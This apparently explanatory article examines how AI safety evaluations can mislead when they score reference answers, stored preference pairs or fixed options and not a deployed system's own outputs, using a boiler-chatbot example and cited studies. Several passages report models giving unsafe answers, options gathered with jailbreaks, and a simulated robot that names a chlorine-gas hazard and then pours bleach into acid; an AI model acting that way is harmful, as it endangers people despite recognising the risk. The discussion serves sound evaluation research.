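# When Safety Evaluations Score Reference Answers Instead of the Deployed System's Actual Outputs

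## What does it mean to score a reference answer instead of the system's output?

An AI evaluation is a test that scores how capable, useful or safe an AI system is. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it releases a model, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), often in a system card, the developer's report on a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. Regulators have begun to rely on the same scores. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the basic procedure as giving the system an input and then grading what it produces. A score therefore describes the system only if the system produced the graded text, under the conditions its users meet. If the text came from an expert or a dataset, the score describes that source instead.

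Suppose a company that sells gas boilers runs a support chatbot. To test it, an evaluator collects 1,000 customer questions, and heating engineers write a good answer to each one. None of the engineers' answers is harmful, but 4% of the chatbot's replies to the same questions are, for instance because they tell a customer who smells gas to try relighting the boiler. Graders will report a failure rate of 0% if they read the engineers' answers, and about 4%, or 40 failures, if they read one chatbot reply per question. Both figures are accurate, but customers never see the engineers' answers, and the 0% would be the same if the company had installed a far more dangerous chatbot or no chatbot at all.

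The engineers' texts are reference answers, meaning responses that an expert, a dataset builder or another model wrote or selected before the test, and that the system under test did not produce. A live output is a response that the system generates itself when it gets the prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that picks the next action, and researchers with a background in that field use the term on-policy evaluation for scoring responses sampled from the system under test, and off-policy evaluation for scoring responses from some other source.

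### Where a substitute can enter

A test begins with a prompt and, in a conversation, a history of earlier turns. The system writes one or more responses, and if there are several, somebody has to select which one counts. A grader, which may be a person, a rule in code or another model, then scores the response. The system includes more than the model. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a model and the software around it working together. The boiler company's customers likewise use a deployed system, which consists of the model and the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, routing, tools and interface.

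The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), backed by ten governments and blocs including the United States, the European Union and Japan, separates generating outputs (prompt format, model settings) from evaluating them (scoring criteria, graders). It also says that a test of a customer-facing application should approximate real use in its prompts, interaction style and task complexity. Most arguments about evaluation quality concern grading, such as whether the rubric is fair or whether a model can grade as well as a person. Substituting a reference answer for the system's output is a problem with generation, so even a perfect grader cannot correct it.

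| Part of the test | What can take its place | In the chatbot example | What the score then describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | A reference answer | Graders read the engineers' answers | The engineers' writing |
| Freedom to write any response | Fixed answer options | The chatbot picks between a safe and an unsafe reply that the evaluator wrote | How well the chatbot picks from that menu |
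| History | A supplied history: earlier turns that come from the evaluator | The evaluator writes four turns and the chatbot only the fifth | A reply in a conversation that the chatbot might never have reached |
| Selection | A choice that depends on the correct answer | The chatbot writes five replies and someone with the answer key keeps the best | The best attempt, which a customer has no means of finding |
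| System | A different version | The test runs on the bare model, without the company's filters and instructions | A relative of the product |

The selection row uses an oracle, which is a source of correct information, such as an answer key, that is available during the test but not in deployment. A score that depends on an oracle may serve as an upper bound, meaning the system could not exceed it under stated assumptions.

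The rows differ in how much the score depends on the system. One way to check is to replace the chatbot with a much worse one and see whether the score changes. It usually will if the test uses fixed options, a supplied history or a helpful selection rule, because the system still has to do part of the task, and the score remains evidence about a narrower skill. The score of an unreleased version would change if that version got worse, but the test would miss a fault in the version that customers use. When graders read only reference answers, the score stays the same however bad the chatbot is. A single test can also combine several substitutions, such as having a model that nobody outside the company can use choose from a menu of options at the end of a scripted conversation.

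### Grading a live output against a reference answer

Reference answers are also used in reference-based grading, which is easy to confuse with scoring the reference answer itself. In reference-based grading, the chatbot writes its own reply and the grader compares it with the reference answer. If the engineers' answer to the gas question tells the customer to leave the boiler alone, open a window and call the emergency line, the grader checks the chatbot's reply for the same advice. The score still depends on what the chatbot wrote, so a worse chatbot gets a worse score.

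Anthropic lists reference-based evaluation among the ordinary methods for a model-based grader. It also recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known working output that passes every grader. This shows that the task can be solved and that the graders are set up correctly. If the engineers' own answers failed the company's safety rubric, the rubric would need fixing before anyone tested a chatbot with it. A 100% pass rate for the reference solutions is therefore useful information about the tasks and graders. It becomes misleading only if it is reported without saying that reference solutions were scored.

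Safety tests also use this method. Kaur describes a test in the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which the developer ran 328 held-out prompts and compared the model's responses with a fixed refusal, which served as the reference answer. In four cases, the model's response was judged more harmful than the refusal, so the test found failures in Claude 2's own output.

Grading a system's output against a reference answer can also go wrong, because the reference may be wrong or too narrow, and a good reply then loses marks for being different. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. That evaluation scored the system's actual output, but scored it wrongly. The rest of this discussion concerns evaluations that correctly score a reference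 answer instead of the system's output.

### How far apart the two scores can be

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) is mostly philosophical but includes a short formal treatment of the problem. It argues that principles such as "avoid harm" do not determine how they apply in each case, so someone or something must interpret them, and that a language model's interpretations appear only in what it writes. The mathematics concerns what an auditor can learn about the model's writing from text written by someone else.

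Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response, and let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts, that is, how often each one turns up. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. Drawing a prompt and then letting the model answer it produces pairs with the distribution

$$P_\theta(x,y) = \rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

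The reference answers have a distribution of their own, $q(y \mid x)$, which the dataset builder fixed. Pairing the same prompts with reference answers gives

$$Q(x,y) = \rho(x)\,q(y \mid x).$$

A loss $\ell(x,y)$ measures how bad a response is, on a scale from 0 to some maximum $L_{\max}$. For the chatbot it is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, so $L_{\max} = 1$. The on-policy and off-policy risks are the average losses under the two distributions (the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means "average"):

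$$R_{\text{gen}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[\ell(x,y)], \qquad R_{\text{disc}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x,y)].$$

The subscripts are short for "generative" and "discriminative". In the example, the generative risk is 0.04 and the discriminative risk is 0. Razeghi writes both as functions of $\theta$, but $\theta$ appears in neither $Q$ nor $\ell$, so retraining or replacing the model does not change $R_{\text{disc}}$.

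The result is a limit on how far the two risks can differ:

$$\lvert R_{\text{gen}}(\theta) - R_{\text{disc}}(\theta) \rvert \;\le\; 2\,L_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_\theta, Q).$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of prompt–response pairs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

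For a loss that runs from 0 to $L_{\max}$, the 2 is unnecessary. Razeghi's proof divides the loss by $L_{\max}$ and then applies a standard fact about functions with values between −1 and 1, whose averages under two distributions can differ by up to twice the total variation distance. A loss that never drops below 0 uses only half of that range. Subtracting $L_{\max}/2$ from the loss everywhere leaves the gap between the two averages unchanged and puts the shifted loss between $-L_{\max}/2$ and $L_{\max}/2$. The standard fact then gives a gap of at most $L_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_\theta,Q)$. With the 2 in place, any distance above one half permits a gap larger than $L_{\max}$, which is impossible for two scores between 0 and $L_{\max}$. Razeghi's version is correct, and exact for the wider class of losses that may also be negative, but a harm rate is never negative and so doesn't need the 2.

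The derivation assumes that the model's responses and the reference responses are to the same prompts. Razeghi names HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public collections of human preference judgments, as meeting this condition because they pair each prompt with two stored responses. With equal prompts, the overall distance is the average of the distances at each prompt. It is zero only if the model's response distribution matches the reference distribution on practically every prompt, and whenever it is not zero, the two scores disagree on some loss. An auditor with only stored responses also cannot measure how often a model asks a clarifying question before it answers, or assess anything in a conversation that depends on the model's own earlier turns. If a chatbot asked "Can you smell gas now?" before giving advice, a score based on the engineers' answers would not count that question in its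 favor.

The limit is nearly always useless for free text. With a single reference answer $y^*$ per prompt, the distance at that prompt is exactly $1 - \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, which is one minus the probability that the model writes the reference answer word for word. Suppose the engineer's answer is 200 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model writes one at a time) and the model gives each correct next token a probability of 80%, which is generous. The probability of the whole answer is $0.8^{200}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. The distance is then almost exactly 1, so the inequality permits any gap from 0 to 1, which is the full possible range.

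A distance near 1 is no sign of danger either. A faultless chatbot that paraphrased every engineer would be as far from the reference answers as one that told everybody to relight the boiler. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) provides direct evidence that stored responses are untypical of what a model writes. On 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with stored responses from other sources, models gave their own samples a higher probability than the stored responses in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. This measures how unfamiliar the wording is to the model, and the replies could still be equally safe.

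The obvious repair is to stop comparing wordings. Sort all responses into two groups, harmful and harmless. The chatbot's replies split 0.04 to 0.96 and the engineers' answers split 0 to 1, so the distance between the two sorted distributions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lvert 0.04 - 0 \rvert + \lvert 0.96 - 1 \rvert\right) = 0.04,$$

which is exactly the gap between the scores. The limit is now as tight as it can be, and it is also circular. To know that the chatbot's share of harmful replies is 0.04, somebody must sample live outputs and grade them, and whoever has done that has already measured the on-policy risk and has no use for the inequality.

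### Reweighting the reference answers

Statisticians have long wanted to estimate how one policy would perform from records of another, because a live trial can be expensive or dangerous. Medicine and education are typical cases. Their standard tool is importance weighting. It keeps the stored responses and their grades but counts each response more or less heavily, according to how much likelier it is to come from the system under test than from the source that produced it:

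$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{q(y_i \mid x_i)}\,\ell(x_i, y_i).$$

Here $n$ is the number of stored responses, and the fraction is the weight. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 stored responses had been harmful, and the chatbot were four times as likely as the engineers to write each of those 10. Each would count four times, so the sum would be 40 and the estimate would be 40/1,000, or 4%, without anyone having to grade the chatbot's own replies.

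The method requires full support. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) defines this to mean that the source of the records must give a probability above zero to every response that the target system can produce. The engineers in the example break this condition for harmful answers. They write none, so every $\ell(x_i, y_i)$ in the sum is 0, and the estimate is 0% whatever the weights are.

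According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), when support is deficient, the bias of the estimate depends on the expected reward on the unsupported actions. In the chatbot example, with loss in place of reward, the error is the full 4% that the evaluator set out to measure. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) makes the general point that records hold no information about the reward from actions that the recorded policy never chose. A set of exemplary answers is an especially poor record for estimating harm because its writers deliberately excluded harmful answers.

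If the evaluator adds some harmful examples to the set, the weights become the problem. Each weight's denominator is the probability that the original author would have written the response. Nobody can compute this for a human author, such as a heating engineer. For a language model it can be computed in principle, but many commercial systems do not provide their probabilities. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) explains that the probability of a full response is a product over all its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the target model gives each token of a stored response 95% of the probability that the original model gave it, then after 200 tokens the weight is $0.95^{200}$, about 0.00004. Almost every stored response then counts for almost nothing, and occasionally one counts for a great deal.

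*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) measured how poorly this works. Five systems answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The systems were a Llama 3.3 70B model, an identical copy, a larger Llama model, the first model with a different system prompt, and one set up to be unhelpful. The task was to rank the systems by quality, with GPT-5's grades as the ground truth. Importance weighting, using the first system's recorded responses, ordered 38% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Grading fresh outputs from each system with a cheap model calibrated against GPT-5 ordered 94% correctly.

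They also computed the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative as the weighted ones. For the systems that differed from the first, it was below 1% of the actual number, so nearly 5,000 responses were only as informative as fewer than 50. Even for the identical copy it was only 26%, when it should in theory have been 100%, which suggests that the probabilities themselves were unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but ranking accuracy rose only to 47%.

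Landesberg and Narayan had expected the smoothing to work, and their explanation of its failure applies to safety testing too. Evening out the weights doesn't help if the record rarely contains the kind of response that the target system typically writes. For every target system except the copy, they found that only 19% to 49% of the recorded responses fell inside the region that holds 90% of the system's own output. That coverage shrinks exponentially as responses get longer, even if the probabilities are perfect. Importance weighting may still work for short outputs or for two nearly identical systems, but a support chatbot that writes paragraphs meets neither condition.

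Xiang and colleagues propose avoiding the vanishing weights by matching responses on meaning instead of exact wording, so that two answers with the same advice count as neighbours. They estimated how often people would prefer a given model's answers to those of rival models, a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary importance weighting was off by 0.26 to 0.41 on average. Their method, which used the same human labels and added a panel of small models as graders, was off by 0.01 to 0.10. This is real progress, but an evaluator who has only reference answers cannot use the method, because it needs live outputs from the target model. It saves only the human labour of grading them. It also needs the labelled responses to cover the same range of meanings as the live ones, and no engineer's answer is close in meaning to "try relighting it".

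### What zero failures can establish

Live outputs support a much stronger conclusion than reference answers do, even when both sets contain no failures. Suppose graders read $n$ independent live outputs and none is harmful. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

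$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. With 1,000 clean live outputs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Kaur calculates exact limits for two test sizes in current use, 0.57% after 520 clean prompts and 0.14% after 2,100. If the chatbot in the example has a true failure rate of 4%, the chance of it giving 1,000 clean replies is about $2 \times 10^{-18}$, and a sample of only 74 live replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful one.

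If the engineers' 1,000 clean answers are a fair sample of how they write, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.3% on how often they write something harmful. This is a valid finding about the engineers, but it provides no information about the chatbot. The result is equally compatible with a chatbot failure rate of 0%, 4% or 100%, and scoring a million more reference answers would not change that.

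Kaur proves the general version for test prompts that differ from real users' prompts. Observing zero harms in any number of draws from a distribution $Q$ puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another distribution $P$, unless some assumption links the two, because all the harm may lie in a region that has almost no probability under $Q$ and almost all the probability under $P$. The argument holds for responses too. With reference answers, the linking assumption would have to be something like "the chatbot is about as safe as the engineers", which is what the evaluator wanted to test.

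The 3/n rule requires independent samples, but test prompts tend to come in families of near-copies, and a system that mishandles one is likely to mishandle the others. By the standard correction that Kaur uses, 1,000 prompts in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1, are equivalent to roughly 530 independent ones. The unit of counting matters too. In the Claude 2 test, the developer sampled five responses for each of the 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but reported failures by prompt. Four prompts out of 328 is a usable figure, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from what the developer published.

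For rare harms, a clean run on live outputs is also weak evidence of safety. By Kaur's figures, a system that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of passing a 520-prompt test with no failures, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 94.9% chance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower limit of the exact confidence interval stays at zero until a harmful output appears, which can take an exceedingly large number of samples.

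*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) observes that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding convention does not establish that the count was zero. Four harmful replies in 1,000 is 0.4%, which a table in whole percentages shows as 0%.

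## Does choosing the safe answer show that a model will write it?

Many safety tests have the model rate or choose between answers supplied by the evaluator instead of writing its own. The score still depends on the model, but chatbot users get what the model writes, and a model that can tell good answers from bad ones may not write good ones itself.

### Three ways to score fixed answers

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share of stored response pairs that a model ranks correctly. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one that human raters preferred ($y_w$, for "win") and one that they rejected ($y_l$, for "lose"). The model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one, $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l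 \mid x)$. In a safety test, the preferred response is the safe one. The evaluator runs both texts through the model and reads off their probabilities, without sampling any output from it.

Likelihood scoring uses the same probabilities but keeps the size of the difference, usually as a difference between logarithms. Long texts have tiny probabilities, so evaluators often divide each logarithm by the number of tokens. Dividing by length can reverse the result. Suppose the safe answer has 40 tokens with a probability of 80% each, and the unsafe answer has five tokens with a probability of 30% each. The safe answer scores much higher per token, but the model would write the unsafe answer about 18 times as often. The whole unsafe answer has a probability of $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$, compared with $0.8^{40} \approx 0.00013$ for the safe one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues report both versions, but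 warn that the per-token version may mean little in practice because it is unclear how to sample text from it.

In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists the stored responses by letter and the model picks one. The model does generate output, but often only a letter, and only after reading answers that no ordinary user would have supplied.

### A correct ranking from a dangerous chatbot

To keep the numbers readable, we assume the boiler company's chatbot has only a few possible replies to the customer who smells gas.

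| Reply | Probability | Harmful? | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave the boiler alone, open a window and call the emergency line." | 6% | No | Yes, as the safe answer |
| "Try relighting the boiler." | 1% | Yes | Yes, as the unsafe answer |
| "Press the reset button and wait for it to fire up." | 90% | Yes | No |
| Everything else | 3% | No | No |

The safe answer is six times as probable as the unsafe one, so ranking accuracy on this prompt is 100% and the log-likelihood gap is $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$ in favour of the safe answer. But 91% of the replies that customers receive are harmful, and nearly all of those are a reply that nobody scored.

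Ranking accuracy can also make a model look less safe than it is. If the chatbot gave 1% to the safe answer, 2% to the unsafe one and 97% to a harmless paraphrase of the engineer's advice, its ranking accuracy would be 0% and its harm rate only 2%. A pairwise comparison shows only which of two answers is more probable, and the model may rarely write either. The multiple-choice result can't be calculated from the table because the model would be answering a different prompt.

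Training on stored pairs could produce a chatbot like the one in the table. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of this kind, works with the log-likelihood gap. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the gap in the model under training and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the gap in the reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before this training. DPO minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

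where $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula contains only the gaps, so it does not depend on how probable either response is in itself. Suppose the chatbot began with 20% on the safe answer, 30% on the unsafe one and 50% on other harmless replies, and training moved it to the figures in the table. The loss falls and the ranking goes from wrong to right. Meanwhile the safe answer becomes less likely, and the harm rate triples from 30% to 91%.

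### Better ranking, worse writing

Chen, Malladi and colleagues first tested public models and found that most of those already tuned on human preferences ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one validation set, Llama 2 7B Chat, an open chatbot model from 2023, ranked 53% of pairs correctly when scored per token and 40% when scored on whole texts. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect training would have brought the model to at least 87%.

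The DPO formula partly explains this. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the loss can fall a long way before the trained model ranks the chosen response higher. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than the chosen one, the loss starts at 0.69 and must drop below 0.007 before the ranking flips. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the HH-RLHF preference data. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly.

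They then compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's own response to a competitor's. They sampled 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B at successive points in its training and had GPT-4 judge them. Early on, while the model's weights were still close to the reference model's, the two measures rose together. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. Loss on held-out data was still improving, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where they varied how strongly the reference model constrained training. These results come from a small model and one dataset, so the two measures may well diverge at a different point elsewhere. An evaluator who sees only ranking accuracy can't tell whether a model has passed that point.

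Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained models with the same loss function and varied only where the responses came from. "Offline" models learned from a fixed dataset, and "online" models learned from their own current samples. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The researchers tested all the models on four tasks, including summarisation and harmlessness.

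The offline models classified the stored pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy, while the online models stayed around or just below 50%, no better than chance. But when the models wrote their own responses, the online models reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, although the margin was small on harmlessness. Among the offline models alone, classification accuracy was a poor predictor of the quality of what they wrote.

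Tang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the preferred responses. It fell in every training run, most steeply for the offline models. Offline training often reached high accuracy by making preferred responses unlikely and rejected ones even less likely, as happens to the two scored replies in the boiler example. The example goes further than the experiment, though. The offline models' writing improved for a while, so the probability lost by the stored responses did not necessarily move to bad ones. The classifier in this experiment also measured how far each model had shifted from its starting point, which differs slightly from ranking accuracy. Most of the models had only 770 million parameters, but the gap in writing quality persisted in models of up to 11 billion.

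### Why the average has to run over the model's own responses

The experiments do not rule out a better score on stored pairs. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that no such score can do better if it must meet two conditions. The first is that when a model and its competitor each always give the same response, the model's score must rise whenever the judge becomes more likely to prefer its response. The second is that if a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its score must be 70% of A's plus 30% of B's, and the same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of competitors.

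Together, these conditions leave almost no freedom. Any model is a mixture of single responses, weighted by how often it writes them. The mixture condition therefore makes the score a weighted average over single responses, and the other condition says what each one contributes. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim p_0(y_0 \mid x)}\big[\,h\big(\Pr(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)\big],$$

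where $p_0$ is the competitor and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves its input unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy breaks the mixture condition because it gives a stored pair full weight even if the model would almost never write either response.

Suppose the boiler chatbot competes with an engineer who always gives the safe answer, and a judge prefers harmless replies to harmful ones and splits ties evenly. The 91% of the chatbot's replies that are harmful all lose and the 9% that are harmless tie, so its win rate is 4.5%, even though the ranking accuracy was 100%.

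The proof is about a judge's preferences, which may have little to do with safety. A judge who liked short, confident replies might reward the one about the reset button. For a harm rate, which scores each reply separately, the mixture condition alone gives the on-policy risk, the average loss over the model's own outputs.

### The same gap, different languages

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, compared likelihood scores with the safety of models' actual replies. They took 100 safety questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, each with a safe and an unsafe response, and machine-translated them from English into five other languages. For three open models, they computed the average log-likelihood gap between the safe and unsafe responses, both per token and as DPO does, on whole texts and relative to a reference model. Then they had the models answer the questions and recorded the attack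 success rate, the share of questions that drew an unsafe reply.

| Model and language | Per-token gap | DPO-style gap | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, English | 2.32 | 214.57 | 0% |
| Gemma-2, Swahili | 0.41 | 96.60 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1, English | 1.58 | 27.02 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1, Bengali | 0.04 | 32.21 | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5, English | 1.87 | 13.84 | 13% |
| Qwen-2.5, Swahili | 0.20 | 23.77 | 98% |

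Within each model, the per-token gap broadly tracks safety, which is the best result for likelihood scoring in any of these studies. But the gap can't be converted into a failure rate. At a gap of 0.69, Gemma-2 gave unsafe replies 9% of the time in Chinese, while Qwen-2.5 gave them 21% of the time in Korean. In Swahili, Qwen-2.5 gave unsafe replies to 98 of the 100 questions, even though it assigned tokens in the safe responses about 1.2 times the probability, on average, of those in the unsafe ones.

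The DPO-style gap is misleading for two of the models. Llama-3.1 has a larger gap in Bengali than in English, yet it is six times as likely to give an unsafe reply in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues offer three reasons. The score reflects what training rewarded, not the probabilities that determine what the model writes. It isn't corrected for length. It also requires the model from just before preference training, which developers had not released, so the researchers had to substitute an earlier version.

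They prefer the per-token gap partly because they consider it closer to how a model generates text. That is only half right, since a model's output follows whole-text probabilities, as the 40-token example shows. Also, no formula can correct for the Swahili responses being machine translations of English ones. A model that writes unsafe Swahili will probably use different words.

### Multiple-choice safety tests

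Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, noticed that models scored much higher on safety when they answered open questions than when they picked from multiple-choice options, averaging 94.94% and 78.3% on published tests. Because those tests used different questions for each format, the researchers built a matched set covering five topics, such as privacy and legality. Each open question had a multiple-choice version with a safe option, usually a refusal from a well-behaved model, and a harmful option obtained with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training).

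On the matched set, 14 models averaged about 95% safe when writing answers and 51% when choosing them. Baichuan2-13B wrote a safe answer to every question but chose the safe option for only 45% of them. The average difference between the two formats was only about five points on science questions, so the models could handle multiple choice in general. Wang and colleagues concluded that some models had memorised a style of answering safety questions without understanding what makes an answer safe. They called this fake alignment, though they didn't suggest the models were pretending.

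The scoring rule accounts for some of the gap. A model passed a safety question only if it chose correctly each time the question was repeated with the options in different positions. The paper doesn't describe repeating the science questions this way. With two options in both orders, a model that guesses passes 25% of the questions, and one that always picks the first letter passes none. Three models scored 20% or less, which is below guessing and looks more like a bias towards one position than a preference for harmful answers. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo passed 96% under the same rule, so a high score was possible.

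Stronger evidence comes from a follow-up experiment in which the researchers trained two of the weakest models to answer the open questions with the safe options. Both models then wrote safe answers to 100% of those questions. But one model's multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 17% to 29%, and the other's fell from 11% to 7%, even though the correct options were the answers they had just learned to write.

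Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful answers to choose from and no option to refuse. They tested 14 models in seven formats, from a plain open question to instructions to pick an option, explain the choice and describe a procedure. GPT-4o gave harmful help on 1.0% of the plain Chinese questions, but on 31.0% when it had to choose an option and explain why. For DeepSeek-chat-V3.2, the rate rose from 0.0% to 72.3%.

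A model that endorses a harmful option is partly just agreeing with text the evaluator supplied. The researchers therefore also counted only the replies that gave concrete steps or other information of real use to someone intent on harm. Averaged over all models, these made up about 5% of replies to the plain questions in both Chinese and English. When the models had to choose an option and explain why, the share was 53.4% in Chinese and 51.7% in English. Judges read and graded the models' written replies, so these failures are real outputs, though under an unusual prompt.

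For some models, the results depended heavily on the answer options in the prompt. Deleting the four options but keeping the instruction to answer and explain lowered GPT-4o's rate in Chinese from 31.0% to 8.7%. Adding a fifth option, "I refuse to answer", to the English version lowered GPT-4o's rate from 34.3% to 1.3% and Qwen3-Max's from 66.0% to 1.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 70.0% to 64.7%. A developer could report either 34.3% or 1.3% for GPT-4o on the same harmful questions, depending on whether the prompt included the refusal option, and neither figure would measure how the model answers people who ask without giving it options.

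In both of these studies, fixed options made models look less safe than free writing did, but they can also make models look safer, so multiple choice isn't a reliably conservative test. *SC-Safety* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which two models were asked whether experiments that chill a human body to −40 °C are appropriate. Both picked "controversial", which the grader accepted as safe. When then asked for detailed steps for cooling a person's ankle to −20 °C for half an hour, one model refused and the other gave a procedure involving ice packs. This is a single example, and the follow-up was a more dangerous request than the original question. But Qwen-2.5's Swahili results show the same direction of error across 100 questions, in a test that scored likelihoods instead of chosen letters.

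### The case for fixed options

A program can mark fixed-option answers at almost no cost, and anyone with the same model, prompt and settings can repeat the test. Free text needs a grader, and graders make mistakes. When Xu and colleagues compared an automatic grader with a majority vote of three people on a three-point safety scale, the two agreed exactly on 77% of answers and were at opposite ends of the scale on 15%. An error rate that high can hide the difference between two good models. Fixed options avoid grading errors if the answer key is right and the program reads the model's choice correctly.

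The format also suits some products. Chen, Wu and colleagues point to form filling, content moderation and tool use, where software picks from a list. For a moderation system that must label each post "allow", "remove" or "send to a human", a multiple-choice test with those options is close to a test of the product.

Fixed-option tests are repeatable, but a model's choice can still depend on the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled the options for GPT-4o, it chose the same answer in only 66.7% of the cases where it complied both times, though this was well above the 25% expected from chance. Fixed options are useful as a cheap first screen or as a test of whether a model can recognise a hazard, but evaluators also need a sample of live outputs to establish what the model does about one.

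### From saying to doing

When a deployed system takes actions, even its written answers can be a poor guide to what it will do. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six current models as robot controllers. Each of its eleven tasks pairs a harmless-sounding instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, a colleague asks the robot to put leftovers in the waste beaker, but one leftover is bleach and the beaker holds acid. Every task comes in six settings, from a chat question about what an imagined robot should do to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. The information that reveals the hazard is available in all six. If the model declines, a scripted operator pushes back up to three times. The full benchmark has 11,480 episodes, including harmless versions of each task to test for excessive caution.

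Averaged over the six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, an increase of 33 percentage points (95% interval 22 to 43). The rate rose sharply in the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The three closed models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase as a group. A chat test would therefore have estimated the closed models' average fairly well, but it would have rated DeepSeek's model about as safe as the two GPT models.

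In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the danger before going ahead, so ignorance of the hazard explains only a minority of the failures. DeepSeek's model wrote that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, then poured it in and mentioned the gas in its report. It would presumably have answered a multiple-choice question about mixing the two chemicals correctly.

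Unlike the multiple-choice studies, this one compares live outputs from two different interfaces. The scoring also differs, because a program checks what happened to the objects in the simulator, whereas a language model grades the chat answers. Alt compared that grader with human labels on 50 answers and found agreement on 48, but only three of the 50 had been graded unsafe, so the check provides little evidence about how reliable the grader's "unsafe" verdicts are. The study also used only eleven simulated tasks, a small number for drawing conclusions about any one model.

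Models sometimes acted more safely when the test came closer to real control. In one task, the robot must light a candle that stands just below a cotton curtain. Models acted unsafely in 29 of 60 episodes when they read a description in chat, in 57 of 60 when they answered from a photograph, and in 14 of 60 when they controlled the robot step by step through a text log. The log stated the curtain's height above the candle, whereas models had to judge it from the photograph.

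## What changes when earlier turns or steps are supplied?

A deployed chatbot reads its own earlier replies before it writes the next one, and a web agent (a model that operates a browser) works from the page its last click opened. Many tests supply this history instead, so the system produces only the next turn or step. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, calls this static evaluation because the system's response does not affect later turns. In an interactive test, each response helps determine what the system sees afterwards.

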